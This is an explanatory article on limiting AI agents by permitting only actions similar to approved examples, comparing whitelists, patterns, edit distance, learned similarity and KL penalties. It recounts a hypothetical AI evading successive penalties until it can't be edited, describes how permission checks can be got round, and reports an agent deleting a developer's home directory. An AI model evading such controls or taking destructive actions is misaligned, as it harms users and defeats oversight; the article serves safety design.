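# How to measure whether an AI's action resembles an approved example

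## Approval by resemblance to approved examples

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or moving a robot arm. The people who deploy an agent can limit what it does by reviewing a number of actions, storing the acceptable ones as approved examples, and letting the agent do only what resembles an approved example closely enough. The agent can then handle small variations of familiar work without asking for permission, but it can't take unfamiliar actions until somebody has reviewed them.

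Programmers already use a simple version of approval by resemblance. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, asks its user for permission before it runs a command such as `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The user can approve the command once, or can choose to see no more prompts for `npm test *`. The asterisk stands for any text, so a single approval covers every command that begins with `npm test`. This rule treats commands as alike if they have the same opening words. The designers could instead have compared what the commands do to the files on the machine, or features that a neural network extracts from the commands. Each measure would allow a different set of actions, and most of the method's safety depends on which one the designers choose.

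### From blacklists to whitelists

The vocabulary comes from computer security. A blacklist names the only things a system must refuse, whereas a whitelist, or allowlist, names the only things it may do. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, contrast antivirus software, which blocks known bad programs, with whitelisting software, which allows only known good ones. They judge that whitelisting can be significantly more effective against unknown malware. Attackers increasingly tailor their programs to a particular target, and a list of known threats cannot include a program that nobody has seen before.

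Security engineers have an older argument for the same preference, which is that omissions from a whitelist are easier to notice than omissions from a blacklist. If an administrator forgets to whitelist a harmless program, somebody's work stops and that person complains, whereas a harmful program missing from a blacklist may go unnoticed even after it runs. However, Sedgewick and colleagues warn that an organisation needs dedicated staff to maintain a whitelist.

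Blacklists are also hard to trust with a capable AI system because the system itself searches for options the list has missed. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with an imagined AI whose programmers give it the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it finds the option of giving people heroin. The programmers catch the plan in time and attach a large penalty to administering heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedules, and it plans research into a new drug that isn't listed. Later patches lead it to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to plan an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After one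 more patch, it goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well. But its abilities keep growing until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will, and it then finds the option of altering human brains to release large amounts of their own opiates.

Suppose an AI has preferences U₁, and X₁ is the best option it can reach under them. The programmers dislike X₁, so they add a penalty P₁, which gives the AI new preferences U₂ = U₁ + P₁. For a while the best option under U₂ looks fine. Then the AI becomes able to conceive of more options, and the new best one, X₂, turns out to be very much like X₁, with just enough changed to escape P₁. Yudkowsky calls X₂ the nearest unblocked strategy. It arises because options similar to X₁ keep most of what made X₁ score well, and the penalty covers only some of them.

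He expects the pattern under three preconditions, which he sets out in the same Arbital entry:

- The system must be searching, so that when one option is blocked it can come upon a similar option that meets the same criterion. Even a poor search will do. If an early chess program keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason, a ban on that move may well send the queen to the left edge.
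- The domain must be too rich for anybody to check all the neighbours of the forbidden option. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, and a designer who bans the centre can verify that no other square plays the same role. Nobody can do the same for every chemical or trick that works roughly like heroin.
- The designers must lack an exact statement of what they value in the domain. Chess is rich, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess programmer never has to patch the definition of winning.

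The evidence is a thought experiment and an analogy with people who obey the letter of the law. When a legislature outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to the closest practice that is still legal. Yudkowsky grants that law-abiding humans make poor analogies for algorithms, though they do show the pattern occurring in at least one kind of agent that meets the preconditions. A commenter whom he addresses as Paul accepted the reasoning, but thought that a design of the form "maximise this, minus a penalty for the bad cases" looked so plainly doomed that reasonable people would be working on something else. Yudkowsky replied that he expected advanced agents of other designs, including agents built around human approval, to end up maximising something over a rich space too. They disagreed about which systems people will build, but neither thought that a list of prohibitions would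 work on a system that does maximise over such a space.

Yudkowsky concludes that AIs should work inside "conservative categories containing actively whitelisted strategies" rather than consider every conceivable plan except some forbidden ones. As a system grows more capable, it conceives of plans that its designers never considered. A whitelist refuses these plans by default, while a blacklist permits them.

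### Conservative concepts

A whitelist of exact actions would be nearly useless to an agent, which seldom needs to do the same thing twice. Approval has to extend beyond the listed actions, and the difficulty is deciding how far. Yudkowsky illustrates this in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* with a guessing game. Someone has a class of numbers in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not, but at least four rules fit these answers.

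| Rule | Numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹ |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Nine |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Seven |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Four |

All of these rules fit the answers, so the answers can't be used to choose between them. An ordinary learning program tends to choose the first rule because it is the simplest, but that rule accepts numbers that resemble the confirmed cases only in being odd. The last rule avoids this mistake, but it has learned nothing that applies to new numbers, so it rejects 7. Yudkowsky's conservative concept lies between the two, as a simple rule that also accepts as few cases as possible. These two aims conflict, and he gives no formula for balancing them.

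His other example, the burrito problem, has higher stakes. An AI sees five burritos and five things that are not burritos, and must then make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If it has learned only the exact molecular configurations of the first five, it cannot make a sixth. If it has learned the simplest rule that separates the two groups, that rule need not exclude poison, since no poisoned burrito was among the negative examples. The designers could add one laced with botulinum toxin, but the AI might still not learn to avoid ricin or radioactive iodine. There is always another negative example to add, just as there was always another patch to add in the happiness story. Conservatism relies instead on the positive examples. All five real burritos are non-poisonous and have countless other properties that nobody thought to list, so a concept that stays close to them has a fair chance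 of keeping those properties.

Arbital's version of the concept covers the objects that caused the images rather than the images themselves, because two burritos can produce identical photographs when only one is poisonous. Yudkowsky also extends the idea from objects to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people normally do, rather than build molecular machinery that assembles a burrito, and it might flag an unusual step for its user to check. He concedes that a strong enough search could still find dangerous cases inside a narrow concept.

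Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the same point about manufacturing. Suppose a system has detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and must produce a new screwdriver. If it uses the simplest concept of a screwdriver, it may make extremely tiny ones, which are cheap and easy to produce. If it uses the smallest possible concept, it may report that it can make none, because it cannot copy any of the 10,000 to the precision of the scan. They want "a pretty average screwdriver", but leave open whether the concepts that would deliver one form a natural kind. People recognise a sensible middle course in each example, but one definition may not pick out the middle course in all of them.

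Not everyone thinks designers need to build in conservatism. In *To me, the most natural way*, a comment on the burrito problem, Paul Christiano (2016) proposed that the AI keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky was not sure this would give the same result as built-in conservatism. If the negative examples were stale and the positive ones fresh, the object most certain to count as a burrito might have every trace of staleness removed, making it fresher than any burrito a person has eaten.

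Three days later, Christiano (2016) went further in *It seems critical to distinguish*. Suppose the designers have a judge, meaning a process they can actually run to determine whether something is a burrito. A system rewarded by the judge will then learn for itself that sticking to definite burritos earns more reward. He thought such a judge might be feasible because it would need to check only about 1% of the output, so it could use about 50 times as many resources to check each item as the producer used to make it. Yudkowsky questioned whether the judge would catch poisons that its builders did not know about. Much of the dispute is about whether a good enough judge can exist. If people have one, resemblance to past examples at most saves effort. Otherwise, their past verdicts are the best available evidence about a new case, and they have to work out how to extend those verdicts to it.

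### The acceptance rule

The idea of "close enough to an approved example" can be written as a formula. Let E be the set of approved examples and *a* a new case. The rule is:

permit *a* if the minimum, over all *e* in E, of d(f(*a*), f(*e*)) is at most t.

To apply the rule, a system turns a new case *a* into a description f(*a*), measures the distance d from that description to the description of each approved example, and keeps the smallest distance. The system allows the action if that distance is no larger than the threshold t and refuses it otherwise. A case therefore passes if it is close enough to one approved example, however far it lies from the others. The cases that pass form the accepted set, which includes many that nobody has looked at. A false acceptance is a case in this set that the people who wrote the rule would have refused.

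If the **representation** f gives two cases the same description, the distance between them is zero and no threshold can separate them. Application whitelisting also depends on which attributes are used to identify a program, although it normally requires exact matches. Sedgewick and colleagues review the options. Software that checks only the folder will run any malicious file placed there. If it checks only the filename, an attacker can reuse a trusted name. A cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the entire contents of the file, avoids both problems, but it changes with every update, so the software blocks each new version until someone adds the new hash. They recommend combining hashes with publishers' digital signatures, and they describe the choice as a balance between security, maintainability and usability.

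The **distance** d determines how much each difference counts. For example, when f describes a command by its verb, folder and filename, d determines whether a change of folder weighs more than a change of filename. The **threshold** t sets how much total difference is allowed, and at t = 0 the descriptions must match exactly. The **stored examples** determine where the permitted regions lie. Adding an example can enlarge the accepted set but never shrink it, because the minimum over a larger collection is never greater. For the same reason, if an example is approved by mistake, the rule also accepts every action whose description is within t of that example's description.

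In the number game, what the rule accepts depends heavily on f. If f(n) is the number itself, d is the ordinary gap between two numbers, and t = 0, the rule accepts only 3, 5, 13 and 19. If t stays at 0 but f(n) is the remainder when n is divided by 2, the rule accepts every odd number. The useless list and the overly broad rule therefore come from the same formula with different representations. Raising t does not fix the first version, because with t = 1 it accepts 4 and 14, both of which the player has already rejected. No value of t works with f(n) = n, because size is the wrong property to compare in this game.

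Taylor and colleagues used a similar construction to define the goal of putting a sandwich in a room. Their system starts with one state, G, that is known to contain a sandwich, and scores any other state by how close its representation is to G's. Suppose the system props a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and puts a rock of the right weight on the scale. The sensor readings would match those for a real sandwich, so the scheme works only if the representation places this state far from G. The acceptance rule uses closeness to decide whether to accept an action, whereas their system tries to increase it. Both need a representation that separates real matches from fakes with the same sensor readings.

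### An agent that frees disk space

A small case is enough to compare the different kinds of representation. An agent has to free disk space on a server, and people have approved one command, `rm /tmp/build-41.log`. The `rm` command deletes a file, in this case a log left in the temporary folder `/tmp` after building a piece of software, which nobody needs any more. The agent now proposes four other actions.

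| Candidate | Action | Effect | What people would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `rm /tmp/build-42.log` | Deletes the next disposable log | Allow |
| B | `rm /srv/build-41.log` | Erases the only copy of an audit record | Refuse |
| C | `find /tmp -name build-42.log -delete` | Deletes the same log as A | Allow |
| D | Shorten a retention setting | Audit records vanish next week | Refuse |

Candidate B keeps the approved command's verb and filename and changes only the folder. Candidate C shares little of that command's wording but does exactly what A does. Anthropic documents that a rule such as `find *` does not cover a `find` command that deletes files, so Claude Code would prompt the user before running C unless a rule allows that exact command. Candidate D deletes nothing when the agent acts, but the loss comes days later.

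Mistakes like this also happen in practice. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent working on a script to clear junk out of `/tmp`. The agent tested whether the script would recognise dangerous targets, including the developer's home directory, and it did. Then the agent's own cleanup step, which reused a variable name from the test, deleted the home directory and left `/tmp` as it was. Cleaning up after a test is routine, so a rule that compared only the stated purpose of each step with approved examples would probably have allowed it.

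## Why no similarity measure is neutral

The approved command `rm /tmp/build-41.log` is closer in wording to candidate B, which erases an audit record, but closer in effect to candidate C, which deletes a disposable log by other means. Several arguments from philosophy and computer science suggest that designers have to choose between these rankings because neither is simply the true one, and that choosing well is about as hard as judging the actions themselves.

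### Similar in what respect

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that two things are similar only in some respect, and that the respect depends on who is comparing them and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape, size and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares more about their weight, and the passengers about destination and owner. They may disagree about which bags are most alike without anyone being wrong. In another of his examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water dyed red with a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

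Actions have the same ambiguity. Goodman imagines someone who is told "Do that again" and asks whether to swat another fly or repeat the same movement. An agent whose user has approved one `rm` command is in a similar position, since "again" could mean the same kind of command or the same kind of result.

Specifying the respect in which two actions are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman objects that it also makes the notion of similarity redundant. Calling two commands similar in that they delete disposable files only means that both delete disposable files. Designers of a whitelist use approved examples because they can't state exactly what makes those examples acceptable. If they could, they could check new actions for that property and discard the examples. They therefore can't fully specify the respect in which a new action should resemble the examples.

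Every pair in a group can also resemble each other without the whole group sharing a property. Goodman describes three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Likewise, every action that a whitelist permits resembles some approved example, but the permitted actions may have nothing important in common, and some may be harmful.

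Goodman went too far if he meant that nobody can define similarity precisely. The psychologist Amos Tversky did so in 1977 with his contrast model. If A and B are the sets of features that describe two objects *a* and *b*, their similarity is

s(*a*, *b*) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A \ B) − βf(B \ A).

The first term raises the similarity score for features that the two objects share, and the other two lower it for features that only one object has. The function f measures the importance of a set of features, and θ, α and β are weights. The formula can be asymmetric, which fits experiments where people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Asymmetry could also help a whitelist, because a feature that only the new action has, such as erasing the sole copy of a file, could count for more than a feature that only the approved example has, although someone still has to choose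 the features and the weights.

Lawyers argue over the same choices when one claims that an old decision governs a new dispute. HYPO, a program Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s for American trade-secret law, describes cases by a fixed list of factors, such as whether a company had disclosed its secret to outsiders. It ranks precedents by the factors they share with the new case, then drafts arguments for both sides. One side cites a favourable precedent, and the other points to factors the cases don't share or cites a closer precedent with the opposite result. HYPO doesn't weight the factors numerically, but its designers still chose which ones to include. In court, the opposing party can dispute that choice for each new case, whereas a whitelist's designers usually make it once, in advance.

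### The ugly duckling theorem

Designers have to choose which properties matter, because counting every property equally makes any two different objects exactly as similar as any other two. Satosi Watanabe, a physicist and information theorist, showed this in 1969. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

Suppose there are n objects and every subset of them counts as a property, which an object has if it belongs to the subset. Each object can be in or out of a subset, so there are 2ⁿ subsets. Any two objects are both in 2ⁿ⁻² of these subsets, because each of the other n − 2 objects can still be in or out. Every pair therefore shares the same number of properties.

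With three objects *a*, *b* and *c*, each of the eight subsets counts as a property, and *a* and *b* share two of them, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}. Counting differences doesn't help, because for any two of *n* objects, 2ⁿ⁻² subsets contain the first but not the second and another 2ⁿ⁻² contain the second but not the first. The approved command and its four candidates make five objects, which have 32 subsets. The approved command shares eight of these with each candidate, so a rule based on this count would have to permit all four or refuse all four.

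Anyone who excludes a subset such as "is either the approved command or candidate D" because it isn't a real property, or a normal way for two things to be alike, has already given it a weight of zero. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson argues that many attempts to keep only a short list of genuine properties fail. For example, the philosopher David Armstrong admits properties formed with "and" but not those formed with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that this leaves each thing with at most one property, so any two different things resemble each other to degree zero. He prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. Goodman had considered weighting by importance but found importance too changeable to support fixed distinctions. This is less of a problem for a whitelist with a single fixed purpose, although the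 designers must still say what is important for that purpose.

Weighting properties by simplicity may seem more objective. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) treats each property as a computer program that picks out a set of objects, and gives a program of length |p| the weight e^(−β|p|). At β = 0, all programs count equally and the ugly duckling result holds. As β rises, shorter programs get relatively more weight, and some pairs become more similar than others. In the limit of large β, the work needed to add an object *y* to an object *x* is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*.

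But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Goodman's best-known example is the invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. "Green" is simpler than "grue" in English, but in a language whose basic words are "grue" and its opposite "bleen", "green" needs the longer definition, with a date in it. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of the same kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language. Simplicity also has no necessary connection with safety, as the burrito problem showed.

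### Distances aligned with a labeller

Designers who accept that they must choose a distance could look for the one that best matches their own verdicts. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define a perfect match in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using an assumed labeller O that gives every case its true label. For images of digits, O stands for human judgement. For a whitelist, O would answer "approve" or "refuse" as the people responsible would if they understood the case.

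A distance d is aligned with O if each case is closer to every case that O labels the same way than to any case that O labels differently. Formally, d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever O(x) = O(x₁) and O(x) ≠ O(x₂). The paper's Lemma 4 states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with O.

Suppose designers have an aligned distance and store two examples, *p* labeled "approve" and *q* labeled "refuse". A new case *a* then arrives.

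- If the true label of *a* is "approve", then *a* and *p* have the same label and *q* has the other, so d(*a*, *p*) < d(*a*, *q*).
- If the true label is "refuse", then *a* and *q* have the same label, so d(*a*, *q*) < d(*a*, *p*).

The designers can therefore classify any possible action correctly, even one nobody had imagined, by measuring its distance from each of the two stored examples and copying the label of the nearer one. This works only because the distance measure already encodes which actions are harmful.

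Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two cases to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. So anyone who can solve either problem can solve the other with almost no extra work.

Lemma 4 means that designers who want right answers everywhere can't avoid a hard question about harm by asking a supposedly easier one about resemblance. The lemma still allows for a useful distance that is only roughly aligned.

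### Oversensitivity and excessive invariance

Suppose a distance *d* is misaligned, so that a harmful case *h* is closer to the approved example *e* than some harmless case *g* is. If *e* is the only approved example, a threshold below d(*e*, *h*) refuses both cases, and a threshold of at least d(*e*, *g*) permits both. A threshold between these values permits the harmful case and refuses the harmless one. Also approving *g* would fix that refusal but would permit whatever lies close to *g*.

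Tramèr and colleagues study the corresponding failures in image classifiers. A classifier is oversensitive if it changes its answer when the image changes in a way that doesn't matter, and excessively invariant if it keeps its answer when the image changes enough to deserve a different label. In a whitelist, oversensitivity causes needless refusals and excessive invariance causes false acceptances.

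Making a classifier less sensitive to small changes can make it ignore changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a classifier that gives every input the same answer is insensitive to all changes and therefore useless. A less extreme system turns every pixel black or white before it classifies an image. It ignores most small changes, but this step can make an image of a 1 identical to an image of a 4.

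Ordinary testing may not reveal that a measure omits relevant features. The same researchers built a classifier to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space of 500 dimensions, and made it ignore ten of those dimensions. It scored nearly 100% on test data, but an attacker could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. A whitelist whose representation omits a few relevant features could also pass its tests, because test cases rarely differ only in those features.

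Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off in 2020 on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. One model they tested was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87% of test images, no matter how someone altered them, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The researchers made 100 altered images automatically, by moving each original towards a similar image of a different digit. One of them also altered 50 images by hand, and 40 people then labelled samples of the results.

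The guarantee was mathematically correct, but people often saw a different digit in images within that distance. The model kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered images but agreed with the human labels on only about 60% (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the handmade images, agreement fell to 12%.

Training a network to resist small changes made it worse at recognizing when a change had altered the label people gave an image. On images where changes of up to 0.3 had altered that label, an ordinary network matched the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data helped, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary one.

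These were small models of simple images, but newer work finds similar gaps in larger ones. *SCOOTER* (2025) compares 15 standard measures of image similarity with people's judgements of how real altered images looked. None tracked those judgements reliably across six methods of alteration, and their ranking changed with the method. Measures learned from data correspond better to human perception on ordinary images, but *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that deliberate alterations can still distort the scores of well-known ones such as LPIPS and DreamSim. Training a measure specifically for robustness reduces the problem.

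In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large, plainly visible changes to images without changing a network's answer. On small colour photographs, the network kept the correct label every time, with almost complete confidence, while a second network recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. In a pilot, five people also did worse than the first network. The changes weren't unusually destructive, since random noise of the same size made the images even harder for the second network to recognise, but it is worrying that the first network didn't react to them. Robustness to small changes didn't protect against this, as its correlation with resistance to the large changes was about zero.

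### A small enough threshold

The best reply to these results is that a whitelist only has to keep harmful actions out, which is easier than labelling every action correctly. If it refuses a harmless action, a person can review that action, though this takes time. Designers could therefore accept a misaligned distance and set the threshold so small that no harmful action falls within it.

The reply's logic is sound. For each approved example *e*, let r(*e*) be the distance from *e* to the nearest case that people would refuse. The rule makes no false acceptances if and only if t is smaller than r(*e*) for every *e*. Designers need only a distance within which they can be sure that nothing is harmful, not the label of every possible action or the exact value of r(*e*). In a domain as small as tic-tac-toe, they could find such a distance by checking every case.

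Elsewhere, r(*e*) is usually unknown, and searching for harmful cases can't establish that a threshold is safe. Finding a harmful case at distance 0.4 shows that r(*e*) is at most 0.4, but a search that finds none may have missed one. In the digit experiment, the automatic method changed the human label on 37% of images within the 0.4 limit, while the person working by hand did so on 88%. Anyone relying on the automatic search would have thought many more images were safe at that distance than actually were.

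A command can be very close to the approved one and still be harmful. Suppose the designers measure distance by counting how many characters they must change to turn one command into another. Candidate A, `rm /tmp/build-42.log`, is one character away from the approved command. So is `rm /tmp/build-4*.log`, which deletes every log whose number begins with 4, including any that a running build still needs. To exclude this command, the designers would have to require an exact match, which would also exclude A. Even an exact match can be harmful if somebody later saves an important file under the approved name. When the representation contains only the text, r(*e*) is then zero and no threshold works.

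A strict threshold on learned features can also exclude ordinary cases while admitting strange ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) tested this with CLIP, a network that converts images and captions into comparable vectors. Photographs typically score about 0.3 for similarity to a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. The researchers set the threshold at 0.6, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the image passed.

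They measured how varied the passing images were using the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance in one independent direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in a single direction, and equals the number of dimensions if the variation is spread evenly over all of them. For CLIP, it exceeded 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A caption of meaningless letters gave much the same result as a sensible one.

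The experiment undermines the assumption that a high similarity score limits the accepted set to a small region of familiar cases. It compared images with captions rather than with approved images, however, so it doesn't give the error rate of any particular whitelist. Among 18 image classifiers, those that best resisted small alterations had accepted sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust confidently accepted far more varied images than people would.

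Yudkowsky's conservative concepts have the same difficulty, and Christiano questioned in 2016 what they were meant to add. In his comment on the burrito problem, he felt "hopeless" about getting a system to extend a concept from examples to new objects as people intended. If people had a judge to decide what counts as a burrito, he would leave caution to the learning algorithm, and he thought Yudkowsky had given no real argument against this.

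Yudkowsky answered that cautiously extending a sample of burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal criterion, which would have to cover every poison people could detect with enough computing power. His position resembles the small-threshold reply, as both depend on staying near known good cases without a full account of harm. The kind of judge Christiano wanted could check the cases around each approved example to help designers estimate r(*e*). But Christiano didn't think people could simply ask the judge to evaluate the finished burrito. He expected some strategy would let the judge succeed, and called finding it the biggest open problem for his approach.

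## Comparing raw actions

The simplest way to apply the acceptance rule is to compare actions as the agent issues them. For a programming agent, this means comparing the text of a command, or the name and arguments of a tool call. A strict comparison requires identical text, while a loose one requires only that the agent choose its actions with roughly the same probabilities as a trusted agent would.

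### Exact matches and patterns

In exact matching, a system stores each approved command, or a hash of it, and checks whether a new command is identical. The check takes very little computation, even with a very long list. People do most of the work, because an agent with permission to run `rm /tmp/build-41.log` needs new permission for log 42 and again for log 43. People also have to prune the list. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that administrators who leave the hashes of old program versions on a whitelist risk letting software with known vulnerabilities run. Many whitelisting products reduce the work by letting administrators name trusted updaters, whose files are added to the list automatically, but the list's safety then depends on those updaters.

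A pattern fixes some parts of a command and lets others vary. The pattern `rm /tmp/build-[0-9]+\.log` accepts any build number, since `[0-9]+` stands for one or more digits. It accepts candidate A, which deletes the next disposable log, and rejects B, which erases an audit record in another folder. It also rejects `rm /tmp/build-4*.log`, because an asterisk is not a digit. In the acceptance rule, the representation f blanks out the build number and the threshold is zero. The pattern works well here because its author knew that the number could safely vary but the folder could not. However, it rejects C, which uses a different command to delete the same log as A.

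Agent software often uses rules of this kind. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a framework whose rules can check a tool's arguments against patterns and take account of how information has flowed between agents, tools and databases. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, allows an action, refuses it or refers it to a person, depending on the tool, its arguments, the current state and the rules in force.

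Checking an action against a pattern takes little computation, but people can misjudge what the pattern covers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a rule for `*.example.com` covers that site's subdomains but not `example.com` itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) attributes the difficulty of permission systems more to reading commands correctly than to the rules. The permission system has to interpret a command the same way as the shell, the program that runs it, or it may approve one action while the shell performs another.

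### Edit distance

Whoever writes a pattern has to decide in advance what may vary. Edit distance avoids that decision by counting every kind of difference. The standard version, which Vladimir Levenshtein introduced in 1965, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The system stores the approved commands and uses this count as the distance in the acceptance rule. The number of steps in the usual algorithm is proportional to the product of the two lengths, which is a few hundred for short commands.

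The approved command, `rm /tmp/build-41.log`, is 20 characters long. Its distances from the three candidates with known text are:

- **A**, `rm /tmp/build-42.log`, is at distance 1, because only one digit changes.
- **B**, `rm /srv/build-41.log`, is at distance 3, because each letter of `tmp` changes.
- **C**, `find /tmp -name build-42.log -delete`, is at distance 20. It is 16 characters longer, which requires 16 insertions, and four existing characters also have to change: both letters of `rm`, the slash after `tmp` and the final digit of the build number.

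Edit distance therefore rates B as much more similar to the approved command than C, even though people would refuse B and allow C. Any threshold that accepts C also accepts B.

| Rule | A (harmless) | B (harmful) | C (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Pattern allowing any build number | Permit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Edit distance of at most 1 | Permit | Refuse | Refuse |
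| Edit distance of at most 3 | Permit | Permit | Refuse |
| Edit distance of at most 20 | Permit | Permit | Permit |

A threshold of 20 would permit every command of up to 20 characters, since 20 edits are enough to replace the whole approved text. One of these is `rm -r /srv`, which deletes the folder that holds the audit record. Even a threshold of 1 permits 3,875 other strings made from the 95 printable ASCII characters. Most of them aren't useful commands, but nobody will have checked which ones are.

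Weighting a changed folder more heavily than a changed digit would move B farther from the approved example and keep A close, but C would still be distant because it uses a different program.

Small differences can also add up. *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds* (2024), a paper on compiled programs, points out that similarity under a threshold is not transitive. If x is close to y and y is close to z, x may still be far from z. With a threshold of 1, `/tmp` is close to `/smp`, which is close to `/srp`, which is close to `/srv`. If a whitelist stored every command it accepted as a new approved example, it could go from accepting commands on the temporary folder to accepting commands on the audit records without anyone approving the change, so only commands that people have approved should serve as examples.

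*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often text comparisons miss commands that do the same job. It tested several measures on 300 equivalent and 300 non-equivalent pairs of commands in Bash, a common language for shell commands, using a similarity threshold of 0.75. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, recognised 39% of the equivalent pairs. A measure that gives more weight to rarer words recognised 46%. A third, which parses each command and compares the programs and the number of options it uses, recognised 20%.

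When these three measures did classify two commands as equivalent, they were right at least 98% of the time, but the test made false acceptances easy to avoid. The researchers made the non-equivalent pairs by shifting one column of their data by ten rows, so most pairs combined commands written for unrelated tasks. Few would have been as similar in wording as the approved command and candidate B. Such pairs matter because, as Westenfelder and colleagues note, changing a single option can completely change a command's output. The experiment is therefore good evidence that comparing text causes many needless refusals, but weak evidence about how often it causes false acceptances.

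Comparing text still takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and lets a person see exactly which characters led to a refusal. It also doesn't require predicting a command's effects. Bash is a full programming language, so no general procedure can determine in advance whether any two commands will do the same thing. A text comparison always produces a result before the command runs, and an agent can't influence that result by misdescribing what the command will do.

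### Closeness to a reference policy

Designers can also compare an agent's overall pattern of choices with that of a trusted agent. In machine learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and these probabilities form its action distribution. The designers store a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before some further training, and measure how far the new policy π departs from it. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

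D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) ln[π(*a* | *s*) / π_ref(*a* | *s*)],

where the sum runs over all actions *a* available in state *s*. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses this formula for language models, with the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or piece of a word, as the action. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It isn't a true distance, because swapping the two policies generally changes the result.

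Developers usually penalize the divergence during training rather than use it as a threshold for permitting actions. They multiply it by a constant and subtract the result from the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh any finite divergence. They estimate the divergence by generating responses with the new model and comparing the log-probabilities that the two models give to the same tokens, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The reference model needs no training, but *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that it still has to process every generated response in full, which can take a lot of computation at scale.

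A small divergence at each step can hide a large change over a long task. Suppose the reference policy takes some risky step with probability 0.001 whenever it acts, and the new policy takes it with probability 0.01. If the policies otherwise choose among the remaining actions in the same proportions, the divergence per step is

0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats.

Over 200 independent steps, the chance of at least one risky step is about 18% under the reference policy (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) and about 87% under the new policy (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A limit of 0.02 nats per step would permit this change.

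The divergence over the whole run is 200 times larger, about 2.8 nats, so designers who measured entire runs would notice the accumulation. Limiting the whole run to 0.014 nats would keep the chance of at least one risky step to at most about 25%, because the probabilities of a single event can't diverge more than the full distributions do. But that limit would leave the agent very little room to improve at its task.

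The divergence also doesn't reflect which actions are harmful. Suppose two commands do the same thing, and the reference policy picks each half the time, while the new policy picks one of them about 58% of the time. This harmless change also produces a divergence of about 0.014 nats. Because the formula contains only probabilities, some researchers have run experiments that compare action distributions with outcomes.

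If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the divergence is infinite for any new policy that sometimes takes it, so the penalty works like a strict whitelist. Very small probabilities can also produce huge penalties, which are useful only if the reference policy is right to be so confident. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that neural networks trained to copy experts could become more confident in situations unlike the demonstrations they had learned from.

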